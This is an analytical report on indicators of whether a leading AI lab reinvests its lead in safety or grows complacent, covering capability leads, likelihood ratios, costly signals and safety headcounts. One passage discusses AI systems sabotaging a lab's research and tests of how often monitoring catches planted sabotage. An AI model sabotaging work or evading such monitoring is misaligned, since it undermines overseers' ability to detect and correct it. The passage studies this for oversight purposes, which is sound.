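# How to tell whether a leading AI lab reinvests its lead in safety or grows complacent

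## A lab's lead and the ways of using it

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A more capable model can also be more dangerous. It may help a criminal break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or act outside the limits its developers set. Labs try to reduce these risks with tests before release, safeguards in the product and longer-term research. This work takes money, computing power and time. Because labs compete for customers and investors, one with a rival close behind has reason to spend those resources on a better model instead.

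A lab that is ahead can delay a release for further testing, or move researchers from products to safety, without falling behind. It can also do neither, since nobody is forcing it to. Observers therefore look for indicators, meaning measurable facts that should differ between a leader that uses its position to reduce risk and one that grows complacent. Examples include staff numbers and the length of testing. To interpret them, an observer first has to know whether the lab has a lead and how big it is.

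### Measuring a lead

A lead is the margin, in time or measured capability, by which one lab is ahead of its nearest rival. One measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them. It fixed the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to do well on those tests.

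Analysts also state leads in months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-point gap between two labs corresponds roughly to a lead of just under a month.

A lab may well lead in revenue but trail in capability. Earning more than its rivals lets a lab pay for more safety researchers and computing power, but it does not delay a rival's next release.

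Leads on Epoch AI's index have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, to June 2026. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and none stayed for 100 days. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's press report on the finding, says the lead changed hands 17 times.

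That wording suggests more turnover among labs than there was, because Epoch counted models, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. A separate Epoch AI list of record-setting models also has 17 entries after GPT-4, but on that list the lead passed between labs only nine times.

| Lab | Model that took the top place | Date | Days the lab stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
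| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | still first at the end of July |

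OpenAI held first place for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. The median completed spell in first place lasted 78 days.

Many of the margins are small. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even where two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. Claude Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks, in one edition of the index and trails it by 0.3 points in another. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company with its own index and scale, put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model on the day it came out.

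Public scores also leave out models that labs haven't released. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored 5.8 points higher than the best model from any other lab on Epoch's list, a lead of about five months at the trend rate. Anthropic closed that gap in 47 days, probably in part because it already had a comparable model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June. So in April, OpenAI may have led in released models while trailing in unreleased ones.

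Epoch's count stops in June 2026, but the turnover has continued since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements, lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a ten-day span that month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

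A leading lab therefore cannot plan on keeping its lead for a year. It can plan on weeks, though OpenAI's record suggests that a strong lab sometimes gets six or seven months. That is long enough to delay a release for more testing, but a research programme that needs two years to produce results can produce them only if the lab continues it after losing the lead. The short lead also limits what anyone should expect from a promise to pause that applies only while the lab is ahead.

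### Reinvestment, complacency and two neighbours

Safety reinvestment means using a lead to reduce risk by more than rivals, customers or the law would have forced. If a statute obliges every lab to publish a safety plan, publishing one doesn't count as reinvestment. Neither does fixing a data leak if large customers would otherwise refuse to buy the model. Reinvestment is hard to identify because an assessor has to estimate what the lab would have done under such pressure alone, which nobody can observe directly.

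Complacency means having that room and letting safety effort stay flat or shrink relative to the hazard of the models the lab is building. A safety team that stays the same size is a bad sign if the lab's models have become much more dangerous, but may be harmless otherwise. Some leaders fit neither definition, such as a lab whose safety effort keeps pace with the hazard only because the law requires it.

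A leader can also use its lead to gain a bigger one. Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was answering, accused Anthropic of roughly this, citing among other things an in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before Anthropic's public call to slow the frontier. Such spending is compatible with reinvestment as long as safety work more than keeps up with the hazard the spending creates. If safety work falls behind, the lab is complacent under the definition, however hard its engineers work. A lab may say that it is building a lead now to use for safety later, but outsiders can hold it to that only if it names the point at which it will stop extending the lead.

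A lab may also keep its safety spending flat because its lead is too small to let it spend more. If a lab is 0.3 points ahead on an index where the uncertainty range for a single model spans about six points, it cannot safely assume that it is ahead at all. Flat safety spending at such a lab is better evidence of competitive pressure than of complacency. The distinction matters for policy because easing the competition would help a pressured lab do more on safety but could make a complacent one worse.

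### Whether a lead helps or hurts

People who think a lead helps safety argue that only a leader is in a position to prioritize it. This view is most closely associated with Anthropic. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build the technology responsibly and so raises the standard for the industry. He writes that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Calvin's list includes a blunter version from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz counts this among the items that Amodei conceded could have been handled better.

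Amodei's general argument is that rivals copy a leading lab and ignore one that has fallen behind. His example of the delayed models makes a different point, that a lead gives a lab room to slow down. By his account, the delay gave Anthropic time to build stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, but probably used up a significant part of its lead of several months. A lab without that lead would have fallen behind its rivals. Amodei has an obvious interest in concluding that a lead helps with safety, since this justifies building frontier models. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made large sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

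*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with showing, in a 2016 model, how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people chose between safe and unsafe development in a stylised race. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. This is decent evidence that falling behind tempts people to neglect safety. It is weaker evidence about what a company does with a comfortable lead, because a player in a short game has no organisation that can become complacent.

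A more detailed account of the leader's choice comes from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, with full speed equal to 1. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike that ends the profits of both. In the "pacing" pattern the firm behind always races. The firm ahead runs to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Whether restraint pays depends on the danger. If both firms start at the threshold, moving along it together is worth at least as much to them as racing for ever when

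λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ summarises the risk of disaster under racing, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit falls as the rival's capability grows. Faster progress on safety lowers the threshold for pacing. When the risk is low enough, both firms race. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

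The leader in this model is careful out of self-interest, and it can be careful only by waiting. Neither firm can make the safety threshold rise faster. The model therefore covers delay but not a lab that uses its lead to pay for safety research.

The opposite expectation, that sheltered firms slacken, comes from the economics of monopoly. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He meant that the people running a protected firm may use part of their advantage to work much less hard than they would need to for the most profit. Safety work is a likely place for an AI lab to slacken, because it slows products down and customers seldom notice when it is missing. The capability teams may keep working as hard as ever.

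*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that competition keeps firms careful. In its model, companies that build products on an AI provider's system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally leads to more investment in safety. But they are the provider's customers, so the result applies to rivalry between labs only by analogy.

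Both expectations can be right, because Amodei's argument is about what a lab can do and Hicks's remark is about what it will bother to do. The disagreement is over what motivates a lab once its rivals stop pressing it. Fudenberg and Koh's leader fears a disaster that would end its own profits, while Hicks's monopolist has little to fear. The size of the lead may therefore matter less than how dangerous the lab's managers believe their models to be. Short leads weaken both arguments, because seven weeks at the top leaves little time for safety work or complacency. To tell whether a particular lab is reinvesting its lead in safety or growing complacent, an observer needs facts that are more probable under one outcome than under the other. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

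### Three invented labs

The definitions look clear until someone applies them to awkward cases. Suppose that three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have a comfortable lead.

Alder doubles its yearly safety spending from $100 million to $200 million while its capability spending quadruples from $1 billion to $4 billion. Safety's share of the combined total falls from 9 per cent to 5 per cent. Alder is hard to classify as complacent or not, because the definition of complacency compares safety effort with hazard but gives no unit for hazard. The lab has more than kept up if the hazard from its models grew by half, but has fallen far behind if the hazard grew as fast as capability spending.

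Capability scores do not show how fast the hazard grows. When Epoch launched its index, it estimated that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. At 14 points a year, task length would grow about sevenfold in twelve months. Nobody has shown that hazard grows in proportion to task length, but if it did, doubling safety spending each year would be far too slow. Alder could meet both definitions at once if it did more than anyone forced it to do and still lost ground to the hazard. Complacency would then be the better description, because the public bears the remaining risk however much the lab has spent.

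Birch spends almost nothing extra on safety until one of its models causes an accident, and then spends heavily. Before the accident, it was complacent if its models were growing more dangerous. Angry customers and the threat of new laws would have forced much of the later spending, and only the spending beyond that counts as reinvestment. An assessor could look at whether Birch fixes only the fault that caused the accident or also searches for faults that have not yet hurt anyone, and whether the higher spending outlasts the public attention.

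Cedar reports a large safety budget, most of which pays for fewer wrong answers and fewer service failures. Whether this counts as reinvestment depends on what "risk" means in the definition. Cedar has mainly reduced the risk that a customer gets a bad product, which customers already pay labs to reduce. The distinction between product quality and safety is not sharp, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it less likely to exceed its authority. One way to sort the budget is to ask which items Cedar would keep if no customer could notice the difference. It would probably stop correcting a billing assistant's arithmetic, but if it is reinvesting, it would still test whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen.

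## When a signal tells the two outcomes apart

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that a signal is useless for telling reinvestment from complacency. An observer starts with the odds they would have given before seeing the signal and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × P(signal if reinvesting) ÷ P(signal if complacent)

Suppose an observer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The lab then publishes a long safety report with its new model. The observer guesses that a reinvesting lab would do this with probability 0.6 and a complacent one with probability 0.4. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the observer's confidence that the lab is reinvesting rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the lab instead cancels a finished product because its safety team objected, the two probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.03, a ratio of 10,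 which would raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 91 per cent.

The absence of a rare signal can be weak evidence even when its presence would be strong evidence. Most reinvesting labs in this example never cancel anything, so an observer who looks for a cancellation and finds none should lower their belief that the lab is reinvesting only to 42 per cent. A missing safety report lowers it slightly more, to 40 per cent.

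These probabilities have to be guesses. There are only a few frontier labs and no agreed list of leaders that grew complacent, so nobody can count how often each kind of lab behaves in a given way. The smaller probability deserves the most care, because the result depends heavily on how easily a complacent lab could produce the same signal. If a complacent lab would cancel the product with probability 0.1 instead of 0.03, the ratio drops from 10 to 3 and the belief from 91 to 75 per cent.

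The ratio also compares only two explanations. A lab might cancel a product because a regulator was about to ban it. An observer who thinks this is likely also needs a ratio that compares reinvestment with legal pressure, and that ratio may be close to 1.

### Signals with a common cause

An observer can multiply the ratios of several signals together only if the signals are independent, meaning that once the observer knows which kind of lab it is, seeing one signal doesn't change how likely the others are.

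Suppose a lab sets up a new safety fund with probability 0.6 if it is reinvesting and 0.2 if it is complacent. The fund pays for new staff and for published research. If there is a fund, each of these appears nine times in ten, independently of the other. Without a fund, neither does. The probability of seeing both is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 under reinvestment and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 under complacency, a ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, that gives a 75 per cent probability that the lab is reinvesting. The new staff alone also have a ratio of 3 (0.54 to 0.18), and so does the research alone. Multiplying these two ratios would give 9 and a probability of 90 per cent, which is too high because it counts the evidence for the fund twice.

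The new staff already proved that the fund existed, so the observer learned nothing more from the research. To learn more, the observer would need evidence about something else, such as whether managers ever act on the staff's findings.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can be good evidence of a hidden quality when it is harder for people who lack that quality. In his example, an employer can't see how able an applicant is but can see a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, they may decide a degree isn't worth the effort, while abler people still get one. The degree is then evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If studying were equally hard for everyone, anyone who wanted the job would get the degree, and the employer would learn nothing about ability from it.

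Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to any lab, and a lab can earn it by letting outsiders inspect its safeguards. A careful lab would spend $20 million hosting the inspectors and repairing the few faults they found. A careless lab would have many more faults to repair and would spend $80 million, so it would decline. But if a lab could earn the same reputation by giving $30 million to university researchers, both labs would donate. The donation would therefore not show which lab is careful, even though it costs the careful lab more than the inspection.

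Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to do as it said. The report sorts them into four kinds, which Quek (2020) derived for international relations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the sender bears the loss and whether its later conduct can change the size of that loss.

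| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later | No | A commitment to monitor incidents in real time |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: it can recover some of the cost by doing as it promised | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

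Real actions often mix these kinds of cost. For example, building a testing facility is a sunk cost, but running it is an instalment cost, which the lab can stop paying.

Quek also ran experiments on which signals people find credible. With tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and only high costs increased credibility. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. These results are about what convinces audiences in international politics, who can be wrong about a signal.

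Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give a reason to distrust sunk costs in particular. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A state with aggressive plans gains even more from reassuring its adversaries than a peaceful one does, so it will accept any sunk cost that the peaceful state would. In the same way, a complacent lab that wants regulators to leave it alone might build an impressive testing facility and then ignore the results.

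Patell and Guest describe two further problems, which apply to a lab that makes promises before it takes the lead. First, the sender may grow so powerful that the penalty for breaking a promise looks small. A $10 million penalty might restrain a start-up but hardly bother the same company once it earns billions. Second, the sender's intentions may change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. A lab's lead is far smaller than the dominance Patell and Guest have in mind, so the analogy is loose. Still, an observer should put more weight on what a lab does while it is ahead than on what it promised earlier.

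The size of a cost can also be hard to check. One case study in the CSET report is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The three authors class the lost revenue as an instalment cost and think the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has said the choice lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He may be right, but this is the sender's own estimate of what it gave up, and nobody can observe the sales an earlier release would have brought.

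### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as the number of injuries in a year. A leading indicator measures conditions that make harm more or less likely, such as the number of overdue equipment inspections. Lagging indicators are attractive because they measure the harm people want to prevent. They work well for frequent accidents but badly for rare disasters.

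Suppose a careful lab has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. A year without an accident has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 to 0.95, which raises the probability that a lab is careful from 50 to only 51 per cent. Five such years raise it to 55 per cent. An accident is much better evidence, since it would lower the probability from 50 to 17 per cent, but that evidence is available only after the harm has occurred.

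The oil company BP made a related mistake at its American refineries. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns the leaks, equipment failures and excess pressure that can lead to fires and explosions. BP had concentrated on personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates, and it wrongly took this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

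BP's injury figures were correct, but they measured a hazard with different causes from explosions, so they could improve while the risk of an explosion stayed the same or grew. An AI lab could repeat the mistake by judging its safety by how often its chatbot gives offensive answers. That number may fall every year, but it is poor evidence of whether the lab could stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers.

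The Baker panel also warned that a long period without a process accident may lead to complacency, because people "can forget to be afraid". A clean record can therefore make complacency more likely, even though observers take it to rule complacency out.

Leading indicators arrive earlier, which matters when a lab's lead may last only a few weeks, but someone has to show that they are connected to the harm. A count of safety programmes, for example, can mislead. The panel found that BP's management had overloaded refinery staff with too many initiatives, and this "initiative overload", as the panel called it, may have made process safety worse.

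### What happens when a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose an analyst notices that careful labs publish more safety tests. A reinvesting lab publishes over 20 per model with probability 0.5, and a complacent one with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 5, so an analyst who starts at even odds becomes 83 per cent confident that a lab publishing over 20 is reinvesting. Then a newspaper starts ranking labs by this count. A complacent lab can split one long test into ten short ones, which raises its probability of passing 20 to 0.45. The reinvesting lab's probability rises only to 0.6, because it was already trying. The ratio falls to 1.3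 and the analyst's confidence to 57 per cent, although the tests look the same to a reader.

The ranking may also lead a careful lab to move researchers from a slow, uncertain project to tests it can publish this month, just to keep its place. The published count would then go up while the lab's models became less safe. Composite safety grades, which combine many measures into one mark, create the same incentive.

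One defence is to choose measures that a lab can improve only by doing the work. A lab can split a test with almost no effort, but it is harder for the lab to exploit a test that an outsider chooses and runs. Another is to use facts that the lab did not mean as signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional. A lab's job advertisements, for example, may reveal which skills it lacks. Such facts are harder to trust once an analyst has published a ranking based on them. An assessor could also vary the measures from year to year without warning, though this makes it harder to see whether a lab has improved.

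### Choosing a baseline

A number is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose that one lab, Elm, has tested each new model for 40 days for the past three years, while another, Fir, has gone from 10 days to 25. The current number of days is better evidence of how well each lab checks its models today, but the change over three years is better evidence about complacency, since Elm's models may have become much more dangerous while its testing stayed at 40 days. However, improvement is easier for a lab that starts from almost nothing, and Fir may have done no more than its customers demanded.

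Comparing a leader with its rivals can help separate what it chose to do from what outside pressure forced it to do. Suppose that after a new law takes effect, Elm's testing time rises from 40 to 50 days, while its rivals' average rises from 20 to 28. The rivals' 8-day increase is a rough estimate of how much testing the law forced Elm to add, so only the remaining 2 days might be reinvestment. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, also removes other influences that affect every lab at once, such as a shortage of researchers.

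The method gives the leader too little credit if rivals copy it, as Amodei's "race to the top" predicts, because Elm would then have caused some of the 8 days. It can also make a complacent leader look good if all the labs have let their efforts slip and the leader has slipped least.

An observer can instead compare how a lab behaves when it is ahead with how it behaves when it is behind. Because most leads are short, this works better for decisions that a lab can change quickly, such as release dates, than for the size of its research teams.

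### Whether numbers can capture safety culture

Some critics doubt that any of these measures can get at what matters. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, argues that people should look beyond particular rules and laws to the culture of the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him at length, thinks that rules matter too but that they are hopeless without a strong safety culture, since determined people can game any reasonable set of them. As an argument against relying on indicators, this comes to roughly the following:

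1. Whether a lab handles dangerous models safely depends heavily on what its staff do in situations that no rule foresaw.
2. What they do there depends on culture, meaning shared habits and beliefs about which risks are acceptable and who may object.
3. Indicators measure resources, procedures and results, and none of these is culture.
4. A lab with a poor culture can have the same resources, procedures and results as a lab with a good one, at least until something goes wrong.
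5. Indicators therefore cannot tell the two labs apart.

The first two premises are plausible, and evidence from BP's refineries supports them. BP had internal standards for managing process hazards, but the Baker panel found that its refineries did not always comply with them on time. The third premise is true but proves little. A thermometer is useful even though it measures the length of a column of liquid, because that length changes with temperature.

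The argument fails between the fourth premise and the conclusion. Two labs with different cultures can have the same numbers without being equally likely to have them. An indicator is useful if a good culture makes it more likely, even if there are exceptions. Culture does produce such indicators. The Baker panel surveyed refinery workers, interviewed staff and managers, reviewed documents and sent in technical consultants. It found a very open and trusting environment at one refinery, Cherry Point, and no such environment at three others, including Texas City. It also found problems with the timeliness of equipment inspections and near-miss investigations, and an assessor can count how many of these are late. An assessor could also count staff with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. As far as Robinson knows, he never met such a colleague in three and a half years at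 OpenAI.

The critics are still right about the numbers that are easiest for a lab to publish. The Baker panel had access to the refineries and to BP's records but still could not conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. It had much better evidence of how people behaved than of why. An outsider with a staff count and a few published test results has far less evidence. Surveys also become less reliable if workers know that a bad result will hurt their employer.

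### Using metrics in combination

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more developed set of 14 metrics to track how far AI systems are taking over AI research and development, and how this affects the pace of progress and human control. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from facts about the organisation, such as headcount and the use of computing power. For each metric, the paper discusses how hard it would be to collect, what could make it misleading and how reluctant a company might be to share it.

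The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. It is similar in form to complacency, although the metrics were not designed to detect complacency. A lab could increase its oversight every year and still have a growing gap if the need grew faster.

Chan and colleagues think the metrics are most useful in combination, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. For example, they pair the use of AI in high-stakes decisions with the rate of defects in AI-generated work. Greater use of AI might be harmless if the systems had become more reliable, and more recorded defects might only mean that reviewers were looking harder. Chan and colleagues would therefore also record what kind of review each piece of work received. If both numbers rise while the amount of review stays the same, fewer reassuring explanations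 remain.

The same approach would help with another of their metrics, the number of times AI systems try to subvert a lab's research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. A low count could mean that attempts are rare or that the lab seldom notices them. Chan and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a lab instructs an AI system to attempt sabotage in a test environment and measures how often the lab's monitoring catches these planted attempts. If a lab has found ten real attempts and catches 90 per cent of the planted ones, the true number may be about 11. If it catches only 20 per cent, the true number may be about 50. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones. They may not be, because a system acting on its own might behave differently from one following instructions.

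Here the observer uses the second metric to interpret the first, and so doesn't have to multiply ratios as if the two were independent. Many of the 14 metrics are not independent of each other. Chan and colleagues point out that their measure of computing efficiency and their comparison of AI systems with human researchers both inherit the weaknesses of standard capability tests. If those tests are misleading, all three metrics may mislead in the same direction.

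A combination is also of little use to someone who can see only half of it. Readers can't interpret a low number of reported incidents, for example, without the lab's catch rate. Chan and colleagues expect companies to be wary of revealing subversion attempts, which could undermine confidence in their products, and suggest confidential reporting to governments. They expect companies to be less reluctant to share the results of the sabotage experiment, though a lab would be more likely to publish a good catch rate than a bad one.

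## Safety headcount

One simple question to ask a lab is how many people it employs to make its models safe. The lab's safety share is that number divided by a stated total, such as all employees or all researchers. The number can vary severalfold depending on whom the lab counts.

### Who counts as safety staff

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, divides safety work into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Labs may also have staff who deal with fraud, abuse and users in distress. Internet companies call this work trust and safety, and it overlaps with safeguards. A lab has some commercial reason to employ people in all of these areas.

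| Group | What they do | Why a lab might employ them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make models less likely to cause harm of their own accord | Customers prefer models that follow instructions |
| Safeguards | Stop people from using models for weapons or cyberattacks | A scandal would cost sales and invite new laws |
| Security | Protect models from theft and sabotage | The models are the lab's most valuable property |
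| Trust and safety | Handle fraud, abuse and users in distress | Customers complain and victims sue |
| Policy | Propose rules for labs and governments | The same people can lobby for the lab's interests |

A count of all five groups therefore includes many people whom a complacent lab would also employ. A count of alignment researchers alone includes fewer of them but leaves out the people who stop a model from helping a terrorist. A separate figure for each group would be more useful than any total.

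The count also depends on how the lab treats people who work on safety part-time. If 100 engineers each spend one day a week on safety, the lab could report 100 safety staff, 20 full-time equivalents, or none if it counts only people who work solely on safety.

Safety's share of headcount also depends on whether it is measured against all employees or only technical ones. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises Anthropic's report on its workforce, says that technical employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the company's staff over a year. Technical hiring continued, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If a tenth of the technical employees had worked on safety throughout, safety's share of all employees would have fallen from 6.1 to 5.6 per cent, even though its share of technical employees had not changed.

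### The Glass.ai estimate

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column from March, gives one public count of safety staff. The labs had declined to give Olson staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people, out of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees at the four labs, so the safety share was at most about 3.4 per cent.

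Glass.ai put 119 of the 373 at Anthropic, which leaves 254 for the other three labs. Olson doesn't break that number down by lab, so her figures can't show which of the three does best.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It counted people who make AI tools secure, align them with human values or keep them from sending users into psychosis, as well as safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. By contrast, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. That total of 45 isn't directly comparable with Glass.ai's 254, which includes xAI and comes from a later year, but much of the gap probably comes from the broader definition.

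The Glass.ai count has errors in both directions. Bug-bounty participants are usually not employees, so counting them inflates the share. A crawl can also miss people who do safety work but don't mention it online, and Olson accepts that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that 119 was well below the number of its staff whose day job is making advanced AI less risky. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind described an extensive team across the company. None of the three gave its own figure, and xAI did not reply.

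The labs may well be right that Glass.ai undercounted their safety staff. If they had three times as many as it found, the share would be about 10 per cent, which would give a very different impression of the industry. But Anthropic's reply contains a usable definition of safety staff as people whose day job is reducing risk. If the company knows that 119 is far too low, it could presumably count those people and publish the result.

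The labs' silence is weak evidence for Olson's view that safety may not be the priority they claim. All four labs withheld the number, so silence doesn't distinguish a reinvesting lab from a complacent one unless every lab was complacent. Labs also have other reasons for secrecy, such as not helping rivals recruit their staff. Silence is slightly stronger evidence after a critic has published an embarrassing estimate, because a lab with an impressive number would then benefit from correcting it.

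Surveys have not solved this problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveys companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades them on safety. The survey is voluntary and has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies in the institute's latest report completed it, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. If the companies with the least safety work to report are the most likely not to respond, an average of the answers will make the industry look better than it is.

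Even an exact count would measure effort rather than results. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She uses the example to show how much credit companies get for small humanitarian projects, but it is also a reason not to dismiss a small safety team. A dozen excellent researchers with plenty of computing power may outperform 100 whom managers ignore.

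### Published research as a substitute

Labs publish research but not staff figures, so some analysts count publications instead. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety work changed over time.

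OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell, which is the opposite of what the labs' reputations would suggest. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is based mostly on its output around 2023. Finke also offers a more innocent explanation for the decline, that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had started to publish more.

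The LessWrong version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns that the connection between its measure and the thing of interest is dubious. Readers there pointed out that the study missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts, and so understated Anthropic's safety share. They also noted that DeepMind's share is lowered by the many scientific papers it publishes that have nothing to do with language models, and that the study gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project.

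Another objection is harder to address. One commenter argued that the important question is what fraction of work on frontier language models concerns safety, but that labs rarely publish work that makes those models more capable. Finke asked whether better filtering of public data would help. The commenter thought only private data would.

Safety's share of a lab's publications can be misleading. Imagine a lab that completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects a year, and publishes 12 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects. Safety makes up 40 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its work. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only two capability projects the next year, safety's share of publications doubles to 80 per cent, even if the work itself hasn't changed. A complacent lab could produce this rise by accident, so a rising share has a likelihood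 ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish a complacent lab from one that reinvests in safety.

Sorting the safety papers by subject is somewhat more informative. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category based on its title and abstract.

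| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving the use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpreting how models work internally | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
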